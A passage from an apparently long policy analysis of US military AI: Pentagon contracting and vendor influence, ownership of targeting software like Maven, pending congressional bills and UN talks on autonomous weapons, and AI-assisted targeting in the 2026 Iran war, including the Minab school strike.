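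Sankar's company stood to gain, but the complaint had some merit. Christian Brose, a former Senate staff director who now works for Anduril, described service members working across a dozen chat windows and copying information by hand from one machine to another. Promising products also failed because a startup could run out of money after building a successful prototype but before winning a proper contract.

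The Pentagon's solution was a contract called an "other transaction", which NASA first used in the 1950s. It is exempt from the standard contracting regulations and the law on competitive bidding, and the Pentagon had traditionally used it for research and prototypes. In 2015 the Pentagon set up an office in Silicon Valley. Lauren Dailey, a procurement specialist there, noticed a passage of fewer than 150 words in the 2016 defense law that let a successful prototype go straight into production.

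The Pentagon now often starts by announcing a problem, and companies pitch solutions in short papers, slides and video demonstrations. The Pentagon then gives one or more companies a prototype agreement. Because the pitches count as a competition, it can later give a winner a long-term production deal without another competition. Rejected competitors have less opportunity to protest, and it is unclear how far they can challenge such an award in court.

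The Pentagon made about 1,700 of these agreements in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, when they were worth $18 billion. In 2025 Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software, saying he meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Frank Kendall had encouraged some of them when he ran Pentagon buying under President Obama. But he warned that they are also perfect for sweetheart deals, and that a badly written one makes it very hard to hold a contractor to its promises. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many agreements it had or what they were worth. Congressional auditors found in September 2025 that its data was still poor.

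The two sides can negotiate almost everything in such an agreement, including who owns the data and how the military may use a model. The public will probably never see any limits they agree on. Congress receives a yearly list of the agreements, but the list is not public.

Yeung also looked at nine AI companies that had recently won awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that had. The Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion for them in the last fiscal year, well under 1 percent of its budget. Contributions from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024. Over a decade, the companies' spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million.

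People also move between the companies and the Pentagon. Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon contractors, and Michael Obadal, the Army's undersecretary, came from Anduril. Donald Trump Jr. is a partner in a venture capital firm that backs Reflection AI, one of the companies that signed agreements for classified work in the spring.

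All this shows that the companies have access, but not that they control policy. Yeung acknowledges that the five large contractors spend far more on influence. Some of the increase in donations may reflect the difference between a midterm and a presidential election, and she does not trace any rule on autonomous weapons to a company's lobbying. Elke Schwarz goes further, arguing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Silicon Valley has, for its own benefit, reshaped how the Pentagon does business. Her claim fits the contracting rules, which companies openly campaigned to loosen, better than it fits Anthropic's dispute, in which the Pentagon refused a supplier's terms.

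### Who should own the software

Toh and Mullins, writing on 26 October, think the Pentagon won its fight with Anthropic but remains too dependent on the industry. Their main example is the Maven Smart System, which the military uses in many targeting operations. Taxpayers funded its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military and its allies. The platform combines data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open internet with AI tools that turn it into recommendations about targets. Because the military rents much of this technology, it has limited ability to inspect or control the software that informs its decisions.

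The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, cites as an example a system that Palantir and Anduril designed for troops to communicate in the field. In 2025 the Army called it a "black box" because nobody could tell whether outsiders could access its applications and data. The Army has apparently reduced the problem since then. Michael used the same phrase about Claude in his memo, but the Pentagon did not designate Palantir or Anduril a supply-chain risk.

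Toh and Mullins trace the dependence to a long shift in policy. In the Second World War, government planners set prices and wages and decided how industry would obtain materials. From the end of the 1970s, the government handed more and more technology development to private firms and lost much of its capacity to build and maintain systems. The firms then merged, competition shrank and costs did not fall.

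They want the government to rebuild that expertise, starting with the systems that hold and process battlefield data. They would still let the Pentagon buy commercial technology, and admit that doing more in-house would be expensive and at first inefficient. They also doubt that the military has found an adequate replacement for Claude, although some of the reports they cite date from March. By September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work, about 90 percent by its own figure, but that figure doesn't measure whether the new models do the work equally well.

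Maginnis wants to go much further and have the government own its core military algorithms outright instead of leasing or subscribing to them. In an opinion piece for Fox News soon after the designation, he supported both of Anthropic's limits in substance, calling for a person in the kill chain and no AI surveillance of Americans without strict constitutional safeguards. But he also held that no private corporation should have "an effective veto over how America defends itself." He takes the Manhattan Project as his model and proposes government-controlled research for classified uses and a long-term supply of engineers with security clearances.

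Ownership would solve some problems. Government engineers could inspect the code, investigate a mistaken strike without asking a contractor's permission, and keep a system running if its maker lost interest. But the Manhattan Project, Maginnis's historical model, is less helpful than it looks. The government directed it, while private companies such as DuPont built and ran some of its largest plants. The atomic bomb also had only one customer, whereas commercial sales pay for today's leading AI models. A government laboratory would have to match that spending and compete for the same engineers.

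Toh and Mullins's narrower plan is therefore more practical, because the government could own the data and the targeting platform and replace the models as better ones appeared. Congress is considering a modest step in that direction. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants contractors to justify any restrictions on the technical data they supply, instead of requiring the Pentagon to prove that it needs the data.

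But a government that owned its model could use it for anything it chose, because no outside check would replace Anthropic's veto. Maginnis sees this, so he also asks Congress to pass laws that require human control and limit surveillance.

### What Congress has proposed

Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, argued a week before the deadline that "ad hoc haggling" was the wrong way to make these rules. Sanders and Schneier reached the same conclusion after the talks collapsed. They wrote that if the public finds mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, it should restrict them by law instead of hoping a company will prevent them. They also wanted stronger legal protection for companies that sell to the government. In their letter, defense and AI leaders also said Congress should set the red lines.

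A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, and a new secretary could not simply rewrite it. Legislators would also have to defend it in public. The main objection is that Congress may act too slowly for a fast-moving technology, or pass a law too vague to matter. The bills of 2026 give some support to both concerns.

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a July survey of the proposals, compares six Senate bills:

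| Bill | Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| RAIDA Act | Coons, Reed | Testing and certification of autonomous weapons, with exemptions for some supervised systems that the secretary finds safer, if Congress does not object |
| HALO Act | Schiff | A named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, and tests with a realistic civilian presence |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans on AI nuclear launch decisions, on certain domestic surveillance, and on autonomous killing without appropriate human judgment |
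| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Audits of the riskiest uses and extra human review of uncertain outputs |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Systems that operators can understand and control, and records of targeting decisions |
| WARP Act | Kelly, Cotton | A study of how AI affects operators' skills and judgment |

Schiff's bill would also protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*. That matters for classified work, where an employee or officer may be the only person able to report a violation.

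Elissa Slotkin's bill comes closest to Amodei's view of autonomous weapons. Under the bill, the defense secretary could waive the ban on them in "extraordinary circumstances" if the weapon made no more errors than trained people doing the same job. An early version of the Maven Smart System would have failed that test. It identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow.

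On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which includes rules based mainly on the RAIDA Act. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, had added a provision to keep people in charge of lethal force. The draft contains the same three bans as Slotkin's bill but omits the waiver. It would write into law the reviews now in Directive 3000.09, require tests in realistic conditions, and set up a database of failures and near misses. Operators would have to learn how to question and override a system.

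The draft is less restrictive than the word "ban" suggests. It forbids lethal attacks by autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human judgment, the same unclear word the directive uses. It also requires commanders and operators to keep "ultimate human responsibility", defined to include the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" an attack, comply with the law, and understand the situation in which the weapon operates. A person on the loop could apparently meet that standard without approving anything. Liang observes that the committee largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

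Enforcement could be difficult too. The draft would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that the weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Liang finds the draft less specific on surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. A ban that did not clearly cover purchased data would not resolve Amodei's main worry about surveillance.

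The House bill is looser than the Senate bills, but it would cover decision-support systems, which the Senate's bans mostly leave out. It would make the Pentagon update Directive 3000.09 and extend it to software that recommends or materially influences decisions about force. The Pentagon would still write the new policy, though the House bill lists subjects it must cover, including testing, human intervention and accountability. Just Security notes that none of the Senate bills specifies how much time or information an operator needs for meaningful approval, so an officer who approves hundreds of targets in a shift could probably comply with all of the bills.

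Neither version had become law by mid-October, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate bill on 14 July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its version eight days later by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). It also arranged to attach a disputed bill on voter identification to that version before sending it to the Senate. The Senate's version had still passed only in committee by 15 October, when Cooper and Burke compared the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

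Congress usually passes a compromise defense bill in December or January, so some of the AI rules may still become law. But the delay shows that even rules the committee's Republican majority had accepted can be held up for months by disagreement about something else. Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept signing contracts and moving work to new models.

### The UN decision

A law passed by Congress would not bind Russia or China. On 21 November, after thirteen years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that experts have two years to draft a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia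 has also resisted binding rules.

Both countries are reluctant, so a nonbinding text seems more likely than a binding treaty. It could give armies a common vocabulary and make it more embarrassing to field a weapon that nobody can stop. But Albert considered the existing nonbinding declaration too weak, and a binding treaty would be hard to verify because inspectors cannot easily tell whether a drone waits for human approval. For the next few years, the limits on American weapons will probably have to come from American contracts, Pentagon policy or Congress.

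### One drone attack under three sets of rules

Suppose an Army unit wants a commercial AI model to direct twenty drones against rocket launchers behind enemy lines. The enemy jams radio signals there, so for up to forty minutes the drones would search, choose targets and attack while nobody could approve or call off an attack.

If the contract contained Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons, the unit's lawyer should tell the commander not to use that model. If the unit went ahead, the supplier would probably never find out, because it could not see into a classified network. It might learn of the attack from a whistleblower or a newspaper, as Microsoft learned about the Israeli unit's use of Azure. It could then sue for breach of contract or decline to renew, but it could not switch the model off. The June presidential memo would also forbid a shutdown unless the government agreed.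 The unit could also avoid the ban by using another company's model.

Under a contract for all lawful uses, the supplier would have no say. If the supplier were Google, an objecting officer could quote the contract's nonbinding wording on autonomous weapons, but nobody could enforce it. Only people inside the Pentagon could stop the attack. A lawyer might find that the drones could not reliably distinguish a launcher from a truck, the officials who review new weapons might reject the drones, or the commander might decide against the plan. They all ultimately answer to the defense secretary, who has ordered the department to adopt AI faster. If officials waived the directive's safeguards, the Pentagon would have to tell the defense committees, but the attack might be over before Congress could respond.

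Under the Senate committee's text, the forty minutes without contact would probably make the plan illegal, because nobody could intervene in an attack or stop it. The rule would apply to every supplier's model, and the secretary could not waive it. A lawyer who objected could cite an act of Congress instead of a policy. The committees could cut off money for the drones and demand the targeting records that the law would require. They would still have to learn about the plan, but members with access to classified information could do so more easily than a supplier without it.

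Suppose the unit then changes its plan, finding a frequency that the enemy cannot jam and giving an officer a screen and a button that can stop any of the drones. If each drone attacks ten seconds after choosing a target, the officer has ten seconds to notice that a supposed launcher is a cement truck, and less when several drones choose targets at once. Albert and Camosy would still forbid this, because nobody approves the attacks. The Senate text might allow it, since the officer can supervise the drones and stop them. That would depend largely on how much human judgment the Pentagon considered "appropriate" for such a weapon.

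## What the war with Iran showed about AI in combat

The United States has already fought a campaign in which software proposed targets and people had to approve them quickly. It attacked Iran together with Israel on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. Supporters of military AI cite the more than 1,000 targets that American forces struck in the first 24 hours, while opponents cite the primary school that was among them.

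### Maven and Claude

American planners used the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that grew out of the program Google left in 2018. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes a platform that puts information from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data. Computer-vision models search the images and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. An analyst can confirm or reject each one, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it in time, order a strike and watch the result, all on one screen. According to the Pentagon's AI chief, this used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved the information between them by hand.

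Analysts can apparently ask Claude questions about the battlefield in plain English, and it can look for patterns in thousands of detections that the vision models have already made. So when a news report credits Claude with finding a target, Claude may only have ranked or summarized what other software or human analysts had found.

Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon had cleared for classified settings. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how this dependence came to alarm Emil Michael, a Pentagon official. After the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access, and Michael worried that some guardrail would make the model refuse in "the next fight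 like this one". The war with Iran began less than two months later, and the military kept using Claude in it because Trump's order allowed six months to phase the model out. Ma's article, from the second week of the war, mentions no case of Claude refusing an instruction.

### What officials confirmed and what the press reported

Officials have said little on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, and that AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days, according to RTÉ. On 8 April the White House said that more than 13,000 targets had been struck in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Senior officials said that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons. But the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment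 on how well the system had performed, Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a summary by The Decoder. The Post's description of Maven's role relied on three unnamed people familiar with the system, according to OODA Loop. The Guardian reported that Maven also recommended weapons, based on stocks and each weapon's past performance against similar targets, and used automated reasoning to assess whether a strike was legal.

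Some later accounts go further. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It would be surprising if the software had found all of them, because the military compiles long lists of targets before a war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to make these lists. Software has much less influence over who dies if it only ranks the targets people have listed than if it chooses them itself.

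Estimates of how much Maven sped up the war also conflict. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry write that the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If planners without Maven could manage nearly half the pace in 2003, the tenfold figure can't describe the number of targets struck. It may describe a gain in how much each analyst can do. The pace fell after the first day. Al-Monitor reports that it settled at between 300 and 500 targets a day after three weeks, and the White House total averages about 340 a day.

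### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said that more than 150 people died, about 120 of them schoolchildren. Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. In its investigation *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), published by The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Associated Press called it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

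The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Air Force Times reported that a wall went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016, and that the school had its own website. It also had playgrounds and brightly painted walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target. According to Just Security, a preliminary American inquiry concluded that US forces were probably responsible and traced the error to this outdated information.

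The Pentagon then opened a fuller investigation. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then came from having to examine failures going back years. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the department intended to hold the report until after the November elections.

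On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the attack and that it was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report. The mission found that American forces had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. It considered this reckless because the Americans knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. Recklessness does not require purpose, so Trump's statement in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose does not rebut the finding. The finding is not a court verdict, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have made a more convincing case.

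None of these findings shows that AI contributed to the strike. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who built the target lists. Arquilla, the defense analyst, wrote that the deaths were blamed on AI's use of old data. He called the strike "a terrible man-machine failure", but that is his own account, not an inquiry's conclusion.

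The Defense Intelligence Agency had already labeled the building, so the target probably did not come from software. Software could still have moved the school up the target list, or made the attack so easy to arrange that nobody looked at a recent photograph. Defense One (2026) argued that the strike shows Maven lets targeting move faster than people can check each step. This is plausible, but old data also caused such mistakes before Maven. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because planners' databases still listed it at its old address.

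One report suggests that software displayed the right warning. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored, for the sake of "expediency", repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence. The alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If the sources are right, the failure was mainly one of command. Lawfare had similarly argued that the problem was the Pentagon's flawed process for choosing targets, whether or not AI was part of it. An army with such a process would probably make more mistakes if it added a tool that produced targets faster.

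### Whether the speed helped

The best defense of Maven is that it does what its designers promised. CSIS cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If Maven collects the data for them, they could spend more time thinking about each target. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

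The exercises support the claim about speed, but the comparison with 2003 does not show how often either group chose a wrong target. CSIS also relies partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, which sells the system. The time Maven saves helps analysts think only if their commanders let them use it that way, and commanders can also use it for more strikes.

Arquilla thinks they did. He blames an Air Force "obsession with high operating tempo" for the strike on the school and for the air strikes that he says hit nearly two dozen other schools and 10 hospitals in the following weeks. But his main complaint is strategic. *In Iran, air power fails America once again* (Arquilla, 2026) argued in the spring that bombing an enemy's homeland rarely wins a war and that AI has not changed this, and he expanded the argument in August. American bombers flattened North Korea's cities, and that war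 ended in a draw. They dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than on Nazi Germany, and the United States still lost. In 2001 the Taliban withstood weeks of bombing and fell only after American aircraft began supporting local fighters on the ground.

So far, the war with Iran fits his pattern. The attackers killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and his son replaced him. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that Iran was still striking American forces in the region in late November and had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to most tankers. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the military used them mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

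This is strong evidence against the idea that faster targeting wins wars by itself. It is weaker evidence against using AI for targeting, because a bombing campaign planned by hand might have failed too. It also does not refute the deterrence argument's more careful claim that speed decides the outcome when two forces are otherwise well matched, because the United States was far stronger than Iran. Its difficulty was turning destroyed targets into a political result.

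Arquilla objects to using AI to do more of something that had not worked before, but he does not oppose military AI in general. He praises its use in maintenance, supplying distant bases and reconnaissance for ground troops. In a 2019 wargame at Fort Benning, a small force with AI managing its reconnaissance soundly defeated a much larger one. He also welcomes autonomous drones that support soldiers in battle.

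### Removing safeguards before building new ones

Kane and Chaudhry criticize the Pentagon for not building enough capacity to test the AI it now adopts so quickly. They do not think it should have moved slowly, and they say many of the rules it removed were long overdue for removal.

In January the Pentagon set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by statute. The Pentagon also told the services to adopt the most advanced new models within 30 days of release. On 1 May it increased the number of companies whose models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry write that it did not add staff, testing facilities or legal capacity to match. A presidential memorandum signed on 5 June made reliability one of its four pillars but assigned no office or money to ensure it.

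They argue that language models need more testing than the Pentagon's older AI, which did one task and stayed the same. A language model does many tasks, and its maker keeps changing it, so a test of last month's version may reveal little about this month's. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave made-up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The figures don't measure the error rate in Iran, because those models are now old and Maven supplies its model with documents and data instead of asking it trivia, but they illustrate why the Pentagon needs tests on its own tasks.

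Adopting AI models too quickly could also discourage soldiers from using them. Kane and Chaudhry point out that if nobody has identified where a model fails, soldiers may learn not to trust it and work around it. The Pentagon would then have formally adopted the model, but its staff would have gone back to older methods.

The war does not show that waiving any rule led to a mistaken strike. The label on the school was years older than the Barrier Removal Board, and the old safeguards had not corrected it. Kane and Chaudhry's case is better understood as a warning about future errors. Citing a book on Project Maven, they write that the program can now handle 5,000 targets a day, about fifteen times the average pace of the Iran campaign. A process that failed to correct one old entry at the slower pace would be much less likely to correct one at 5,000 targets a day.

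### What a human check adds

Targeting software can have the same problem as the smart mine on a road full of civilian traffic. Suppose a system screens 10,000 objects, of which 100 are valid targets, and correctly classifies 99 percent of the valid targets and 99 percent of the other objects. It flags 99 of the valid targets and 99 of the other 9,900 objects, so half of its 198 alerts are wrong.

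The share of wrong alerts is high in this example mainly because valid targets are rare. If half the 10,000 objects were valid targets, the same system would flag 4,950 of them and 50 of the others, so only 1 percent of its alerts would be wrong. A list that analysts spent years compiling is probably closer to the second case, while a drone feed over a city is closer to the first. Even so, a 1 percent error rate over 13,000 targets would mean 130 mistaken strikes.

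A person who reviews the alerts can remove many of the errors. The table below uses the 198 alerts from the first case and invented figures for three reviewers. A careful reviewer judges 90 percent of the alerts correctly. A hurried one approves 95 percent of the valid targets but rejects only half of the false ones, and a third approves every alert.

| Reviewer | Valid targets approved | False targets approved | Share of approved targets that are false |
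|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 89 | 10 | 10% |
| Hurried | 94 | 50 | 35% |
| Approves everything | 99 | 99 | 50% |

The careful reviewer, at ten minutes an alert, would need 33 hours to get through the list, while the hurried reviewer, at three minutes an alert, would need about ten. The shorter time is tempting, and a commander who counted only strikes would also prefer the hurried reviewer, who approves 144 strikes where the careful one approves 99. The hurried reviewer's 45 additional strikes hit five more valid targets and 40 more things that are not targets. This is why Feldstein's description of systems set up to produce as many targets as possible is worrying, even if a person approves every one.

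Extra review time does not correct an outdated label, such as the one that listed the clinic as a barracks. Suppose 20 of the 99 false alerts come from old database entries that the reviewer cannot check against anything else. The careful reviewer will approve all 20, along with about 8 of the other 79, so nearly a quarter of the approved targets will be false. In Minab, a recent satellite image or the school's website would have helped far more than another hour with the agency's label.

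It is hard to establish how much time people had to review each target in Iran. Arquilla divides a day by about 500 targets and gets just under three minutes for each, which he calls "a terrible rush" for whoever had to approve the strike. But this is the average interval between targets, and many people can work at once. If 50 officers shared the work, each would have almost two and a half hours per target. Many targets had also been on lists for years before the war. The Pentagon has not disclosed how many people reviewed targets or how often they rejected one, so outsiders cannot tell whether approval was a real check.

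There are still good reasons to doubt that it was. Kane and Chaudhry note that automation bias is well documented in teams of people and machines, and they expect language models to make it worse. A model can present ranked targets with exact coordinates in fluent prose, which makes a weak recommendation look like finished staff work. Arquilla thinks Israeli officers in Gaza tended to defer to their targeting software in the same way. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that misunderstandings about AI's role in the Iran strikes obscure how readily militaries trade deliberation for speed. That trade would be worth examining even if AI turned out to have had nothing to do with the school.

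### What the war can show about fully autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system. If Cooper's description is accurate, a person decided on every strike that Maven proposed, so its record in Iran is mainly evidence about how people approve strikes at high speed. The United States may also have used autonomous weapons. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in June, the moderator, Missy Ryan of The Atlantic, mentioned "some of its new autonomous weapons" among the new technology on the battlefield. Her remark does not identify the weapons or establish whether any attacked without human approval. In *AI Goes to War*, Klare (2026) wrote in March that most of the unmanned systems in American arsenals were still designed for people to control remotely.

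The war therefore provides little evidence for or against Amodei's view that Claude was not reliable enough to run a weapon by itself. A model could be good at ranking targets for an analyst but bad at attacking them without one. The war does suggest that Anthropic's red lines allowed extensive military use, since Claude supported one of the most intense air campaigns in decades without anyone having to violate the red line on autonomous weapons.

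The school strike supports both sides of the argument about human control. Supporters of autonomous weapons can say that people could have stopped the attack and did not, so human approval is a weaker protection than it sounds. Opponents can reply that a fully autonomous system using the same database would have attacked the school too, and nobody would have been there to read the warnings. That reply seems right to me only for a weapon that relies on the database, since one that examined the building before impact might have detected the playground and turned away.

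But a military could require a person to approve each strike and still let the missile abort if its sensors detect something that does not match the approved target. This would provide part of what Palmer Luckey wants from smart weapons without crossing Anthropic's red line, because the software could cancel a strike but not start one. The military would need to test the software carefully, since an enemy might paint a playground on the roof of a barracks to make missiles abort.

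Ukraine offers more direct evidence about autonomy. Arquilla describes operators there who guide several drones toward the fighting and identify the targets, then let AI carry out the final attack. AI also takes over when Russian jamming cuts the radio link. These drones have more autonomy than Maven had in Iran, though a person has usually chosen the target. Robert Sparrow, the philosopher of the responsibility gap, told Jacobin it was not clear to him whether the Russian drones that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia were fully autonomous, because a person had chosen to attack gas tanks and had picked the service station to send them toward.

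To learn whether such drones make fewer mistakes than soldiers, researchers would need to compare how often the drones and human pilots attacked unintended targets under similar jamming. Armies at war have little reason to publish either number.
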